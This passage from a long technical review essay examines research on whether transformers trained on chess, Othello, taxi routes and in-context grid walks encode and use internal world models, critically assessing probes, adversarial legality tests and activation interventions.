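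The force they recovered was also only approximate. Its average error was 24.5%, which is large for a law of physics, and symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus an extra expression in r and the star's mass. Internò and colleagues treat this as recovery of the inverse-square law, which somewhat overstates the result.

Their result supports the narrower conclusion that poor extrapolation after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the original network lacked the information. It doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) simulated a network trained to report the hidden variables of its world. A probe read those variables accurately, even though much of the variation in the network's activations concerned other things. If the force accounts for a similarly small part of the variation in the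 orbit network, fine-tuning on a few examples could easily make the network rely on something else.

Vafa and colleagues could accept all this and still defend their test, because people use large pretrained networks mainly by adapting them to new tasks, and a representation that adaptation erases or leaves unused is of limited practical value. But training also affects how much a network relies on its representation of the state. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compared networks for solving 2×2 and 3×3 cube puzzles, with and without explicit training on the state of the cube. Probes decoded the state more accurately from the explicitly trained networks. When the researchers replaced the encoded state with a different one, those networks were also more likely to choose a good move for the new state.

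## February 2026: chess models forced into illegal moves while the board stays readable

Interventions show whether a network uses an encoded state, but only in the cases researchers choose. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026), András Balogh and Márk Jelasity instead searched for cases where chess networks make illegal moves. They found such cases for every network they trained, although probes could still read most of the board. They concluded that the board the probes read has little to do with the moves the networks choose. Their evidence for the failures is much stronger than their evidence for this conclusion.

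### Searching for an illegal reply

The study tests only soundness, because learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples is impossible in general. A single legal sequence after which the network's most probable move is illegal disproves soundness, but chess has too many possible sequences for successful tests to prove it. Soundness also applies to worlds with infinitely many states, unlike the tests by Vafa and colleagues.

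To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity wrote an adversary that plays White against the network and makes only legal moves. For each legal move a, it computes the probability that the network would give to every illegal reply r. It then plays the move with the highest such probability:

a* = argmax over a in W(s) of [ max over r not in W(sa) of M(r | sa) ]

Here s is the game so far, W(s) is the set of legal moves after it, sa is the same game with move a added, and M is the network's probability. Suppose the adversary is playing White and has three legal moves. The network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after the first move, 5% after the second and 31% after the third, so the adversary plays the third. If no legal reply has a probability above 31%, the network makes the illegal move and the attack succeeds. Otherwise the game continues, and the adversary searches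 again on its next turn.

The study compares this adversary with four simpler ways of choosing White's moves:

- The board-error adversary picks the legal move after which a probe's reading of the board is furthest from the real board.
- The least-likely-move adversary picks the legal move with the lowest probability according to the network, as in the adversarial version of the taxi detour test.
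- The random adversary picks any legal move.
- The own-move baseline picks the legal move with the highest probability according to the network, so it only corrects White's illegal moves.

### Twenty-four chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of the GPT-2 design, one for each combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Each network has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. Three data sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three, which Balogh and Jelasity call curated, are 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games from Karvonen's study. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Moves are written as a starting square followed by an ending square, the notation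 Toshniwal and colleagues used.

One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the network to give equal probability to every legal token, which means first the squares with a piece that can move, then the squares the chosen piece can reach. This second objective teaches the network about legal moves that good players never make. The remaining two objectives add a linear board probe to the last layer and train it together with the network, which pushes the network to make the board readable there.

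On new games from the same source, the networks trained on the three largest data sets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The adversarial test started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from each network's training games, with the adversary playing White. The table gives the share of games in which the adversary succeeded against two of the networks trained on next-token prediction.

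| White's moves | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Largest board error | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Least likely move | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Network's own | 17.2% | 28.7% |

The strongest adversary won at least 97.2% of its games against each of the 12 networks trained on random games. It also won nearly all its games against curated-data networks that had learned from the full set of legal moves. It was less successful only against networks trained on next-token prediction with one of the two large curated data sets. Another 24 networks with the newer LLaMA design showed the same pattern.

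### How rare errors produce frequent failures

The network trained on 10 million random games predicted legal moves 99.86% of the time, yet the strongest adversary beat it in 97.2% of games. These numbers are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose the network's errors occur independently in 0.14% of positions, and White has 30 legal moves on each turn. The adversary can then choose among 30 new positions, and the chance that at least one of them leads to an illegal reply is

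1 − 0.9986³⁰ ≈ 4.1%

This gives the adversary a 95% chance of success over the 70 turns that White has left in a 150-move game. The average game would last about 23 turns, compared with about 26 in the real games.

So the adversary can succeed nearly 100% of the time even if the network has no large gaps in what it has learned. Balogh and Jelasity infer such gaps because the adversary remained effective when the network sampled its moves from its four most probable tokens at each step. But sampling also makes a network with rare, scattered errors fail more often.

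A worst-case failure shows that a network doesn't follow the rules exactly, but reveals little about how often it breaks them or whether it represents the board. The legal-move rate measures how often the network follows the rules in familiar games, but a high rate could come from relying entirely on patterns found only in those games. The attack success rate falls between the two, as it measures how often a particular search finds an error within one game.

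### What counted as a failure

An appendix divides the successful attacks into illegal moves and cases where the network wrongly predicted the end of the game, but the two parts don't add up to the total success rate. The table shows the difference for the next-token network trained on 10 million random games.

| White's moves | Illegal move | Wrong game ending | Remainder | Average length in moves |
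|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 52 |
| Largest board error | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 44 |
| Least likely move | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 97 |
| Random | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 107 |
| Network's own | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 47 |

Wrong game endings make up about half of the strongest adversary's successes, so the close match with the calculation above is partly luck. These endings are still errors for this network, because every game in its training data ended according to the rules of chess.

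The remainder is large only where the games were long. It probably consists mostly of outputs that are not moves, such as e8q, which Balogh and Jelasity list as a separate type of error in another appendix. They also report that many networks suddenly became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum game length in the training data.

They take this breakdown as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board independent of game length. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, which it adds to the vector for the token there, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game. Even a network that had tracked the board perfectly until then would suddenly receive meaningless input.

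The LLaMA networks support this explanation. LLaMA rotates vectors within each attention step by angles that depend on position, rather than using a table of learned position vectors. Some of these networks could still predict legal moves after move 150, especially those trained on the full set of legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the position encoding is responsible. However, the LLaMA networks also got worse around move 150, and they were less sound overall, mostly because of errors before that point.

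Among networks trained on 10 million random games, the one trained on the full set of legal moves failed more often against random moves (87.4%) than the next-token network (67.3%). The length limit also explains this difference. Illegal moves and wrong endings accounted for only 11.8 percentage points of the legal-move network's failure rate, compared with 25.7 for the next-token network. Training on all the legal moves seems to have made the network more reliable within the training length, so more of its games ran past that length.

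### Lichess games and random openings

At first sight, the Lichess network trained on next-token prediction looks fairly sound, but that impression weakens when the openings are unlike its training games. The researchers replaced the familiar ten-move openings with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves:

| White's moves afterwards | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
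|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Largest board error | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Least likely move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Network's own | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The numbers are consistent with Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that a network trained on good games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, which keep the game close to the training data.

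Shorter games probably also helped the Lichess network. After familiar openings, its games against the random adversary lasted 50 moves on average, less than half as long as those of the network trained on 10 million random games. Presumably it often checkmated the random opponent quickly, which gave it fewer chances to make an illegal move.

In the own-move baseline, 21.2 of the 28.7 percentage points came from wrongly predicted endings. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns. A network that predicts the end of a game after a serious blunder may therefore correctly predict what human players do, even though the test counts the prediction as breaking the rules. This kind of failure shows little about whether the network tracks the board.

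### The case against the readable board

In the abstract, Balogh and Jelasity write that the boards their probes read have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". In the main text they make the weaker claim that the causal connection is limited. Their evidence is that the board-error adversary was weak and that joint training with a probe had little effect, along with a comparison of gradients.

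If a network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, positions that corrupt this board should lead to illegal moves. The board-error adversary made the probes much less accurate, but it caused illegal moves less often than random moves did against all 12 networks trained on random games.

The board-error adversary caused illegal moves in more games than random moves did against 11 of the 12 networks. Against the next-token network trained on 2 million random games, it caused an illegal move in 38.5% of games, compared with 29.8% for random moves, and its games were less than half as long. Random moves caused more failures overall mainly because of the unexplained failures, which probably come from games that passed the training length. So there is some connection between a corrupted board and illegal moves, though strange positions could also confuse the probe and the network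 independently.

The researchers also checked whether the illegal moves provoked by this adversary would have been legal on the board read by the probe. (The main text describes the ratio the other way round, but only the definition in the caption fits the conclusion drawn from it.) These are the shares for three of the data sets:

| Training data | Next token | Next token with joint probe |
|---|---|---|
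| 500,000 random games | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| 10 million random games | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 19.3% | 2.3% |

With the larger data sets, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board. An error in that board therefore can't explain most of these networks' mistakes, which supports Balogh and Jelasity's view. However, illegal moves that were legal on the probe's board are probably too common to be coincidences. Nearly every conceivable chess move is illegal in any given position, so a board with a few unrelated errors would rarely allow the move that the network chose. In the network trained on 500,000 high-quality games with both the legal-move objective and a joint probe, 57.5% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, as one might expect if the probe and the later computation often relied on the same mistaken board.

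### Training with a probe

Joint training made the board almost perfectly readable. With next-token prediction on 10 million random games, the share of squares the probe read correctly rose from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the strongest adversary's success rate hardly changed (97.2% to 97.6%).

Joint training had a larger effect on the Lichess network after unusual openings. After 60 random moves, it reduced the strongest adversary's success rate from 86.4% to 79.7%, and that of random moves from 49.5% to 34.3%. The study's description of the effect as "negligible" doesn't fit these figures well, although chance differences between training runs might explain some of the reduction, since there was only one network for each condition.

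Even if joint training had no effect, the networks might still use their board representations to choose moves. The probe reads the last layer, so training could improve its accuracy by adding a clear copy of the board there, after earlier layers have already computed the move. That copy wouldn't change how the network chooses moves.

### Perpendicular gradients

Balogh and Jelasity computed two gradients with respect to the last-layer vector, one for the probe's loss and one for the next-token loss. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase that loss fastest. The average cosine distance between the two gradients was between 0.966 and 1.000 for all 24 networks, where 1 means perpendicular. They conclude that the probe and the move prediction depend on independent parts of the vector.

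In a space with 768 dimensions, however, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. The measurement therefore shows that the two gradients are not strongly aligned, but a network that used its board for every move could produce the same result.

In the four-corner street, suppose the vector has only two numbers, the taxi's corner and a score for driving east, and is (3, 0) in the middle of the network. The next layer adds 1 to the score if the corner is below 4 and subtracts 1 if it is 4, so the final vector is (3, 1). The output depends only on the second number, while a probe for the corner uses only the first, so their gradients are exactly perpendicular.

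Changing the 3 to a 4 in the final vector doesn't affect the output, but making the same change one layer earlier makes the score −1, and the network no longer predicts E. A test on the last layer would therefore show no connection between the corner and the network's move, even though the move depends entirely on the corner.

Real networks can leave an old board in the residual stream in the same way, because their layers only add to the stream. The last layer's output is also a poor place to look for pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues' term for keeping information for later moves. Attention reads the input to each layer, so later positions can't read the last layer's output.

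### Looking in the right layer

Earlier interventions suggest that it matters which layer is tested. In Othello, Hazineh and colleagues' edits had no visible effect in the last two layers, where the probe was most accurate. In chess, Karvonen found that the board was most readable before the final layers. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in his 8-layer network and didn't reach a similar level until layer 12 in his 16-layer network.

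Karvonen's networks are the closest comparison because they were trained on the same collection of Lichess games, and editing their internal boards did change their moves. They were smaller and read games one character at a time, so the result may not apply to the larger networks. Still, it is hard to see why the internal board would affect moves in one study but not in the other when the training games were the same.

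The middle layers aren't always the right place to intervene, though. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tests an intervention on a 28-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves. The researchers took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the position of the answer with those from the other board. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The replacement had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21.

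A transplant that late may carry over the model's chosen move as well as the board. The control with unrelated boards doesn't separate the two, because those boards would usually have different best moves. The earlier replacements may have failed because attention had not yet brought the relevant information to the token position where the model answers. The result mainly shows that researchers have to search across layers, and sometimes across token positions, before they can conclude that a network doesn't use its representation of the board.

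Balogh and Jelasity don't probe or edit the middle layers in any of their experiments, including those in the appendices. They show that the board decoded from the last layer is often right when the network's move is wrong, but they don't show whether a copy of the board in an earlier layer helped to produce that move.

The types of error suggest that the networks may instead be using the board but applying the rules to it imperfectly. Only two of the study's seven error types, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate a wrong board. The most common errors included moving a piece that is blocked or can't stop a check, and making moves such as jumping over another piece or placing the king next to the opposing king. Networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, which are legal only if no enemy piece attacks the new square.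 A network could have every piece in the right place and still get these moves wrong.

The missing experiment is now fairly easy to run, since all 48 networks and 24 of the probes can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *chess-models* page. Researchers could fit probes at every layer and edit the board represented there to see whether the predicted moves change. They could then examine the positions in which an adversary forced an illegal move. A wrong board in the middle layers would suggest that the network had failed to track the position. If the board was correct, and editing it had changed the network's moves in other positions, that would suggest the network had misapplied the rules.

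## 2025 and 2026: changed rules and worlds described in a prompt

An adversary that plays unusual legal moves leaves the rules of chess alone. Other studies change the rules or the map, in three ways that people often confuse. On the four-corner street, they would look like this:

- Researchers vary the rules during training. The model learns from routes on streets with four corners and on streets with six, and has to work out from each route which street it is on.
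- Researchers change the rules after training, without notice. They close the road between corners 2 and 3 and count E at corner 2 as an error.
- Researchers put the rules or the map in the prompt. The model receives a description of a new street, or sample routes along it, and then a question about it.

Failure on an unannounced change is weak evidence about the model's internal map. A model with a perfect map of the original street would still predict E at corner 2, because its input includes no mention of the closure, and a model that had only memorised common routes would make the same mistake. Success can be informative only where some of the old rules still apply.

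Moves made under the new rules might reveal that the rules have changed. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT separate legal from illegal moves, and also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. So the network's activations contain information about whether a move breaks the rules it learned, but its training gave it no information about what other rule might apply.

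### Two games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, varied the rules during training. They used ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear.
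- Iago is Classic with the tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

They trained networks of the same design as Othello-GPT on 20 million games of one kind, or on 40 million games split equally between two kinds. To compare games with different numbers of legal moves, they scored each network with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the ideal prediction, Q is the network's, U gives every move the same probability, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect network scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98.

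Linear probes could read the board in the mixed networks, as they could in the single-game networks. Chawla and colleagues fitted separate probes for each game and compared the probes' directions, both before and after the rotation that best aligned the two sets.

| Games | Similarity before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Up to about 0.05 higher |
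| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The random baseline is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even two unrelated sets of 192 directions fairly close together. The Iago result of 0.98 is still well above that baseline.

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the network can use rotated activations. They fitted one rotation to the activations for matching Classic and Iago games, using all layers together. They then gave the network a Classic game, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored its predictions as Iago moves. The score was nearly perfect when they rotated any layer except the last, compared with −2.9 without the rotation.

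This shows that the network represents the two games in the same form, but not that it uses a single board for both. The similarity before rotation is 0.03, so the two boards occupy almost unrelated directions. A network that learned the same solution twice, in separate parts of its activations, could give the same result.

The evidence for a shared board is better for the games with different rules. Chawla and colleagues edited the board for one game using the other game's probe, and the network's predictions changed almost as accurately as with the matching probe. This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip, where the two probes are nearly identical, but it means more for DelFlank, where they differ considerably. They made each edit at all eight layers, which they acknowledge may be stronger than necessary.

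### Openings that are legal in both games

Suppose Black plays A4 and traps white discs on B4, C4 and D4 against a black disc on E4. In Classic all three turn black, while in NoMidFlip the disc on C4 stays white. If the moves so far are legal in both games, they don't determine which board is correct. The best prediction is an average over the two games, weighted by how likely each game is, just as the best prediction of a human chess move averages over the player's possible strengths.

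Suppose Classic has a probability of 60% and five legal moves, and NoMidFlip has a probability of 40% and four legal moves. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.6/5 + 0.4/4, or 22%. A move legal only in Classic should get 12%, and a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get 10%.

Chawla and colleagues found that the network mostly uses the same board directions for both games but separates them for squares where the boards are likely to differ. In the last layer, the likelihood that the boards differ at a square explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions for that square differed. From the fifth layer on, a probe could read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

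They traced this estimate mainly to the fourth layer's MLP and one attention head in the fifth layer. To test these components, they used openings legal in both games and measured the probability the model assigned to moves legal in only one. Without steering, 0.48 of that probability was on moves legal in Classic. Steering the components towards Classic raised this share to 0.68, and steering them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

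Disabling the components reduced the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An ordinary legal-move test would largely fail to detect this damage, because predicting legal moves in most positions doesn't require knowing which game is being played.

With Classic and DelFlank, the network settles on one game much earlier. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal under both sets of rules at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal under both, the Classic probe was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer and the DelFlank probe only about 67%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%. Such sequences almost certainly come from Classic games, so it makes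 sense for the network to largely drop the DelFlank board.

The network had trained on 20 million games under each set of rules, so it only had to recognise which set applied and never had to adapt to an unseen rule. Chawla and colleagues also tested only equal mixtures of two games, in one size of network.

### One network for each set of rules

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a separate network on each of four versions of Othello. In two of them, players may move next to any of their own discs, and in two, discs never change colour. The probe scores below give the share of a simple baseline's errors that a linear probe removes. The edit scores run from −1, where the prediction still fits the old board, to +1, where it fits the edited one.

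| Placement and flipping | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the network | Edit with linear probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with flips | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The inverse map is a small network trained to turn a board into an activation vector, which then replaces the original vector at one layer. Without flips, the probe recovers the board as well from the list of moves as from the network's activations, so its success on the activations is no evidence that the network computed the board. In the last version, each square holds the same colour whenever it is occupied. The network therefore never needs to represent colour separately from the square, so an edit may have nothing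 to change.

The result for the third version is less clear, because its legal moves do depend on colour. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map at a single point in the game instead of across all moves, the edit score rose to +0.86. The failed edits therefore show only that one editing method didn't work when applied across the whole game, and the network may still use the board.

In standard Othello, edits made with the linear probe and the inverse map worked best about halfway through the network and failed in the later layers. Hazineh and colleagues had found a similar pattern.

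### Chess with unfamiliar pieces and goals

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions and games excluded from its training. The model had learned to copy Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions. The researchers had removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce such positions in ordinary chess.

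The input is a written description of the whole board rather than the list of moves, so the network doesn't have to track the state. The test measures only how well it applies the rules to a board it is given.

| Positions | Legal move | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
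| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps nearly all the rules. The low agreement with Stockfish there is partly harmless, because a starting position usually has several good moves. In the last row, playing strength really does collapse, although nine out of ten moves are still legal.

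On 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, the network made only 4 illegal moves, all with a pinned piece (one that can't move without exposing its king to check). Only 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece, so the error rate on those was about 1.2%, three times the overall rate. A weakness in one rule can be hard to see in an overall legality score if most positions don't test that rule.

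Whole games show the difference between legal play and strong play more clearly. The network played weakened versions of Stockfish (levels 0 to 4), as well as people and bots on Lichess. The third game, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all.

| Game | Legal moves | Strength against the engines | Share of Lichess players it outranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | Between levels 2 and 3 | 48.5% |
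| Chess960 | 99.36% | Between levels 0 and 1 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | Below level 0 | 8.4% |

In Chess960, the network lost much of its strength against the engines but little against Lichess players. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reported a larger drop for a chess transformer with 9 million parameters, from a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960, where it played only bots.

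Horde changes the rules by giving Black a different goal, and the network had no way of knowing this, so its weak play as Black is little evidence of how well it knows chess. But the changed goal can't fully explain its poor results, because it won fewer games as White, who still has to give checkmate (31 of 250, against 76 of 250 as Black). The unfamiliar army of pawns probably mattered too.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out another limit of such tests. Positions with randomly placed pieces mainly require tactical calculation, because positions that require strategy nearly always resemble known games. Poor play in random positions is therefore evidence more about calculation than about strategy.

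### A city learned from sentences

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) described an invented city to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through further training rather than in a prompt. The city measured 100 by 100 kilometres, with roads one kilometre apart and 1,024 named places. The first training texts gave distances and directions between pairs of places, and later ones described the fastest routes.

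The model gave the exact fastest route 83.6% of the time between places whose routes to one another were missing from the training data. A probe with two hidden layers predicted the model's position along a route with an R² of 0.99 for each coordinate. Xia and colleagues then changed one step in each of 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly. The model's next road was valid only 11.85% of the time when they replaced the road in that step, compared with 58.8% when they changed the distance and 43.6% when they reversed the direction.

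The map recovered by the probe is too imprecise to establish that this is another case of a good map and bad driving. Despite its high R², the probe had an average error of 3 kilometres, or three blocks, and the choice of a valid road depends on the exact intersection. The model may have represented position more precisely than the probe could recover. Xia and colleagues ran the probe only on ordinary routes, so it doesn't show whether the model still represented its position correctly after a change. The model recovered better at turning points that were common in its training data, which suggests that it had learned some parts of the road network better than others.

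### A grid hidden in a list of words

In the third kind of test, the model has to learn the world from its prompt. Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles were of this kind, but they tested only the models' answers. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, also looked inside the models. A small version of their task uses nine words on a grid, which the model never sees:

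| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| city | lamp | rope |
| fish | moon | salt |
| wing | desk | leaf |

The prompt contains a long random walk between neighbouring words, such as "city fish moon lamp rope salt". It then gives examples of a rule, such as lamp to desk and rope to leaf, and asks for the word that goes with "city". The rule is two steps down, so the answer is "wing". "City" and "wing" are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the answer by copying a pair.

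Lepori and colleagues, who presented the work at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026, used grids of 16 and 25 words and lines of the same lengths. They examined three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. To measure whether a model had encoded the grid, they averaged the activation vectors for each word and calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

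where hᵢ is the vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar vectors. They also checked whether words further apart on the grid had vectors further apart. On both measures, the activations generally came to resemble the grid as the walk grew longer.

Yet the models did badly on the task. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the 16-word grid with one-step and two-step rules. They may have reached even that with little use of the grid. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt gave 6 of the 8 possible pairs as examples. Those pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the remaining three would also be right 33% of the time.

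Difficulty with the rule doesn't fully explain the failure, because some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The grid was also less clear in the vectors for the words in the examples than in those for the words in the walk, so the models apparently didn't carry the structure over to the examples, where they needed it.

A simpler task gave a similar result. The models reliably named a possible next word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. The activations encoded the grid about equally well in both cases.

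It is less certain that the encoded structure is a map. A model that mixes each word's vector with those of adjacent words in the text will make neighbours similar even if it has inferred no grid. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tested this in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), using walks that mixed two graphs. The model encoded both graphs at once in perpendicular directions, and transplanting late-layer activations almost completely transferred its preference for one of them. They conclude that the model both infers structure and copies local transitions.

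### Examples from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found in September that adding solved examples to the prompt makes the same kind of task easier. They put up to 32 examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule pairs and answer. The examples used the same grid but put the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer from them. Accuracy rose on all five graph shapes and in all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested in most detail (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters).

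Probes decoded which words were neighbours on the grid about equally well with and without the examples, although the directions that encoded this information changed.

Matsutani and colleagues then removed the directions the probe used, retrained the probe and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. Removing the grid reduced the probability of the correct answer, relative to the control, by more when the prompt contained solved examples. This is good evidence that the examples made the models rely more on a structure they had already encoded. That reliance doesn't account for the whole improvement, because solved examples can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out words already used, as Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge. The control also doesn't rule out that the removed directions carried other useful information.

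Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding solved examples, without success, but they used at most three and kept every word in the same place. Their results therefore show that these models often fail to use an encoded structure with a particular prompt, not that they can't use it.

### How far this reaches the strongest models

Lepori and colleagues also gave their rule task to four models that reason in writing before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Hints about the size of the grid and the kind of rule raised accuracy, but not to 100%. When the prompt listed the coordinates, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly, so their difficulty was in working out the grid or using it.

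The researchers couldn't examine these models' activations, so they couldn't tell which. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but an answer could count as correct without placing any words on the grid. The evidence that a model encodes the grid and fails to use it therefore comes only from the smaller open models. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025, so their scores on this task are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

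## September 2026: the taxi model is opened and a faithful map is found

The networks trained on taxi routes in 2024 are public, so other researchers can examine them to find the source of the tangled map. Beckmann and colleagues did this in September 2026, mostly with the large network trained on random walks. They conclude that this network contains an accurate map of Manhattan and makes illegal turns mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position on it.

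### The intersections

They read the taxi's position with a simpler method than a trained probe. For each intersection, they subtract the citywide average residual-stream vector from the intersection's own average and call the result the intersection's feature, like u₃ on the four-corner street. To locate the taxi, they find the intersection whose average vector is closest to the current vector. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides.

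Accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides, and the lowest was 77.8%. The high overall figure is therefore not due only to busy intersections.

They also extended the position edits to nearly the whole city. Each edit shifts the taxi's encoded position to another intersection next to its destination. Across 24,877 cases, the average probability of the move that would be right from the new position rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections tested, the edit changed the network's choice to that move in more than half of the cases, and for 65.8% it did so in every case. These results show that the network uses its position code, but they cover only single moves beside a destination, so they don't show how reliable the code is late in a long ride.

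The features also contain information about where the intersections are. A linear readout fitted on 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988 for each, compared with 0.534 and 0.474 in an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates.

### The streets

Besides well-separated intersections, a map needs to represent the streets between them. As a first check, Beckmann and colleagues tested which streets leave each intersection by applying the network's final output step directly to the intersection's average vector from layer 31, a technique called the logit lens. Counting every move with a probability above 1% as legal, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

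They used two tests to find out where the streets lead. In the steering test, they took a short prompt and replaced its activations with averages, so that it described no particular ride. They then added the feature of one intersection, fed in a legal move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

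The probing test uses ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass directions, the researchers fitted a linear map from the current vector to the feature of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. They held out a quarter of the starting intersections and tested the maps on those. The maps gave the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves, compared with 0.03% when they shuffled the answers during fitting.

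The two tests have different weaknesses. The steering test measures what the network computes after a move, but on an input that never occurs in real rides. The probing test uses real rides, but a linear map that only shifts the encoded position one block north would get many streets right in a regular grid. Together they give more direct evidence of encoded transitions than the Othello studies did. Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful", which describes the intersections better than the streets, since even with the better street score about one move in ten leads to the wrong place. Some of those errors probably come from the tests, because the network's own turns are nearly always legal on ordinary rides.

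### Position and direction

To work out where the taxi is, the network mostly reads the positions it encoded at earlier moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this its look-back window. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, they erased the position information from all the earlier moves and then decoded the current intersection:

| Earlier positions kept | Accuracy for current intersection |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
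| Last 20 | 99.2% |
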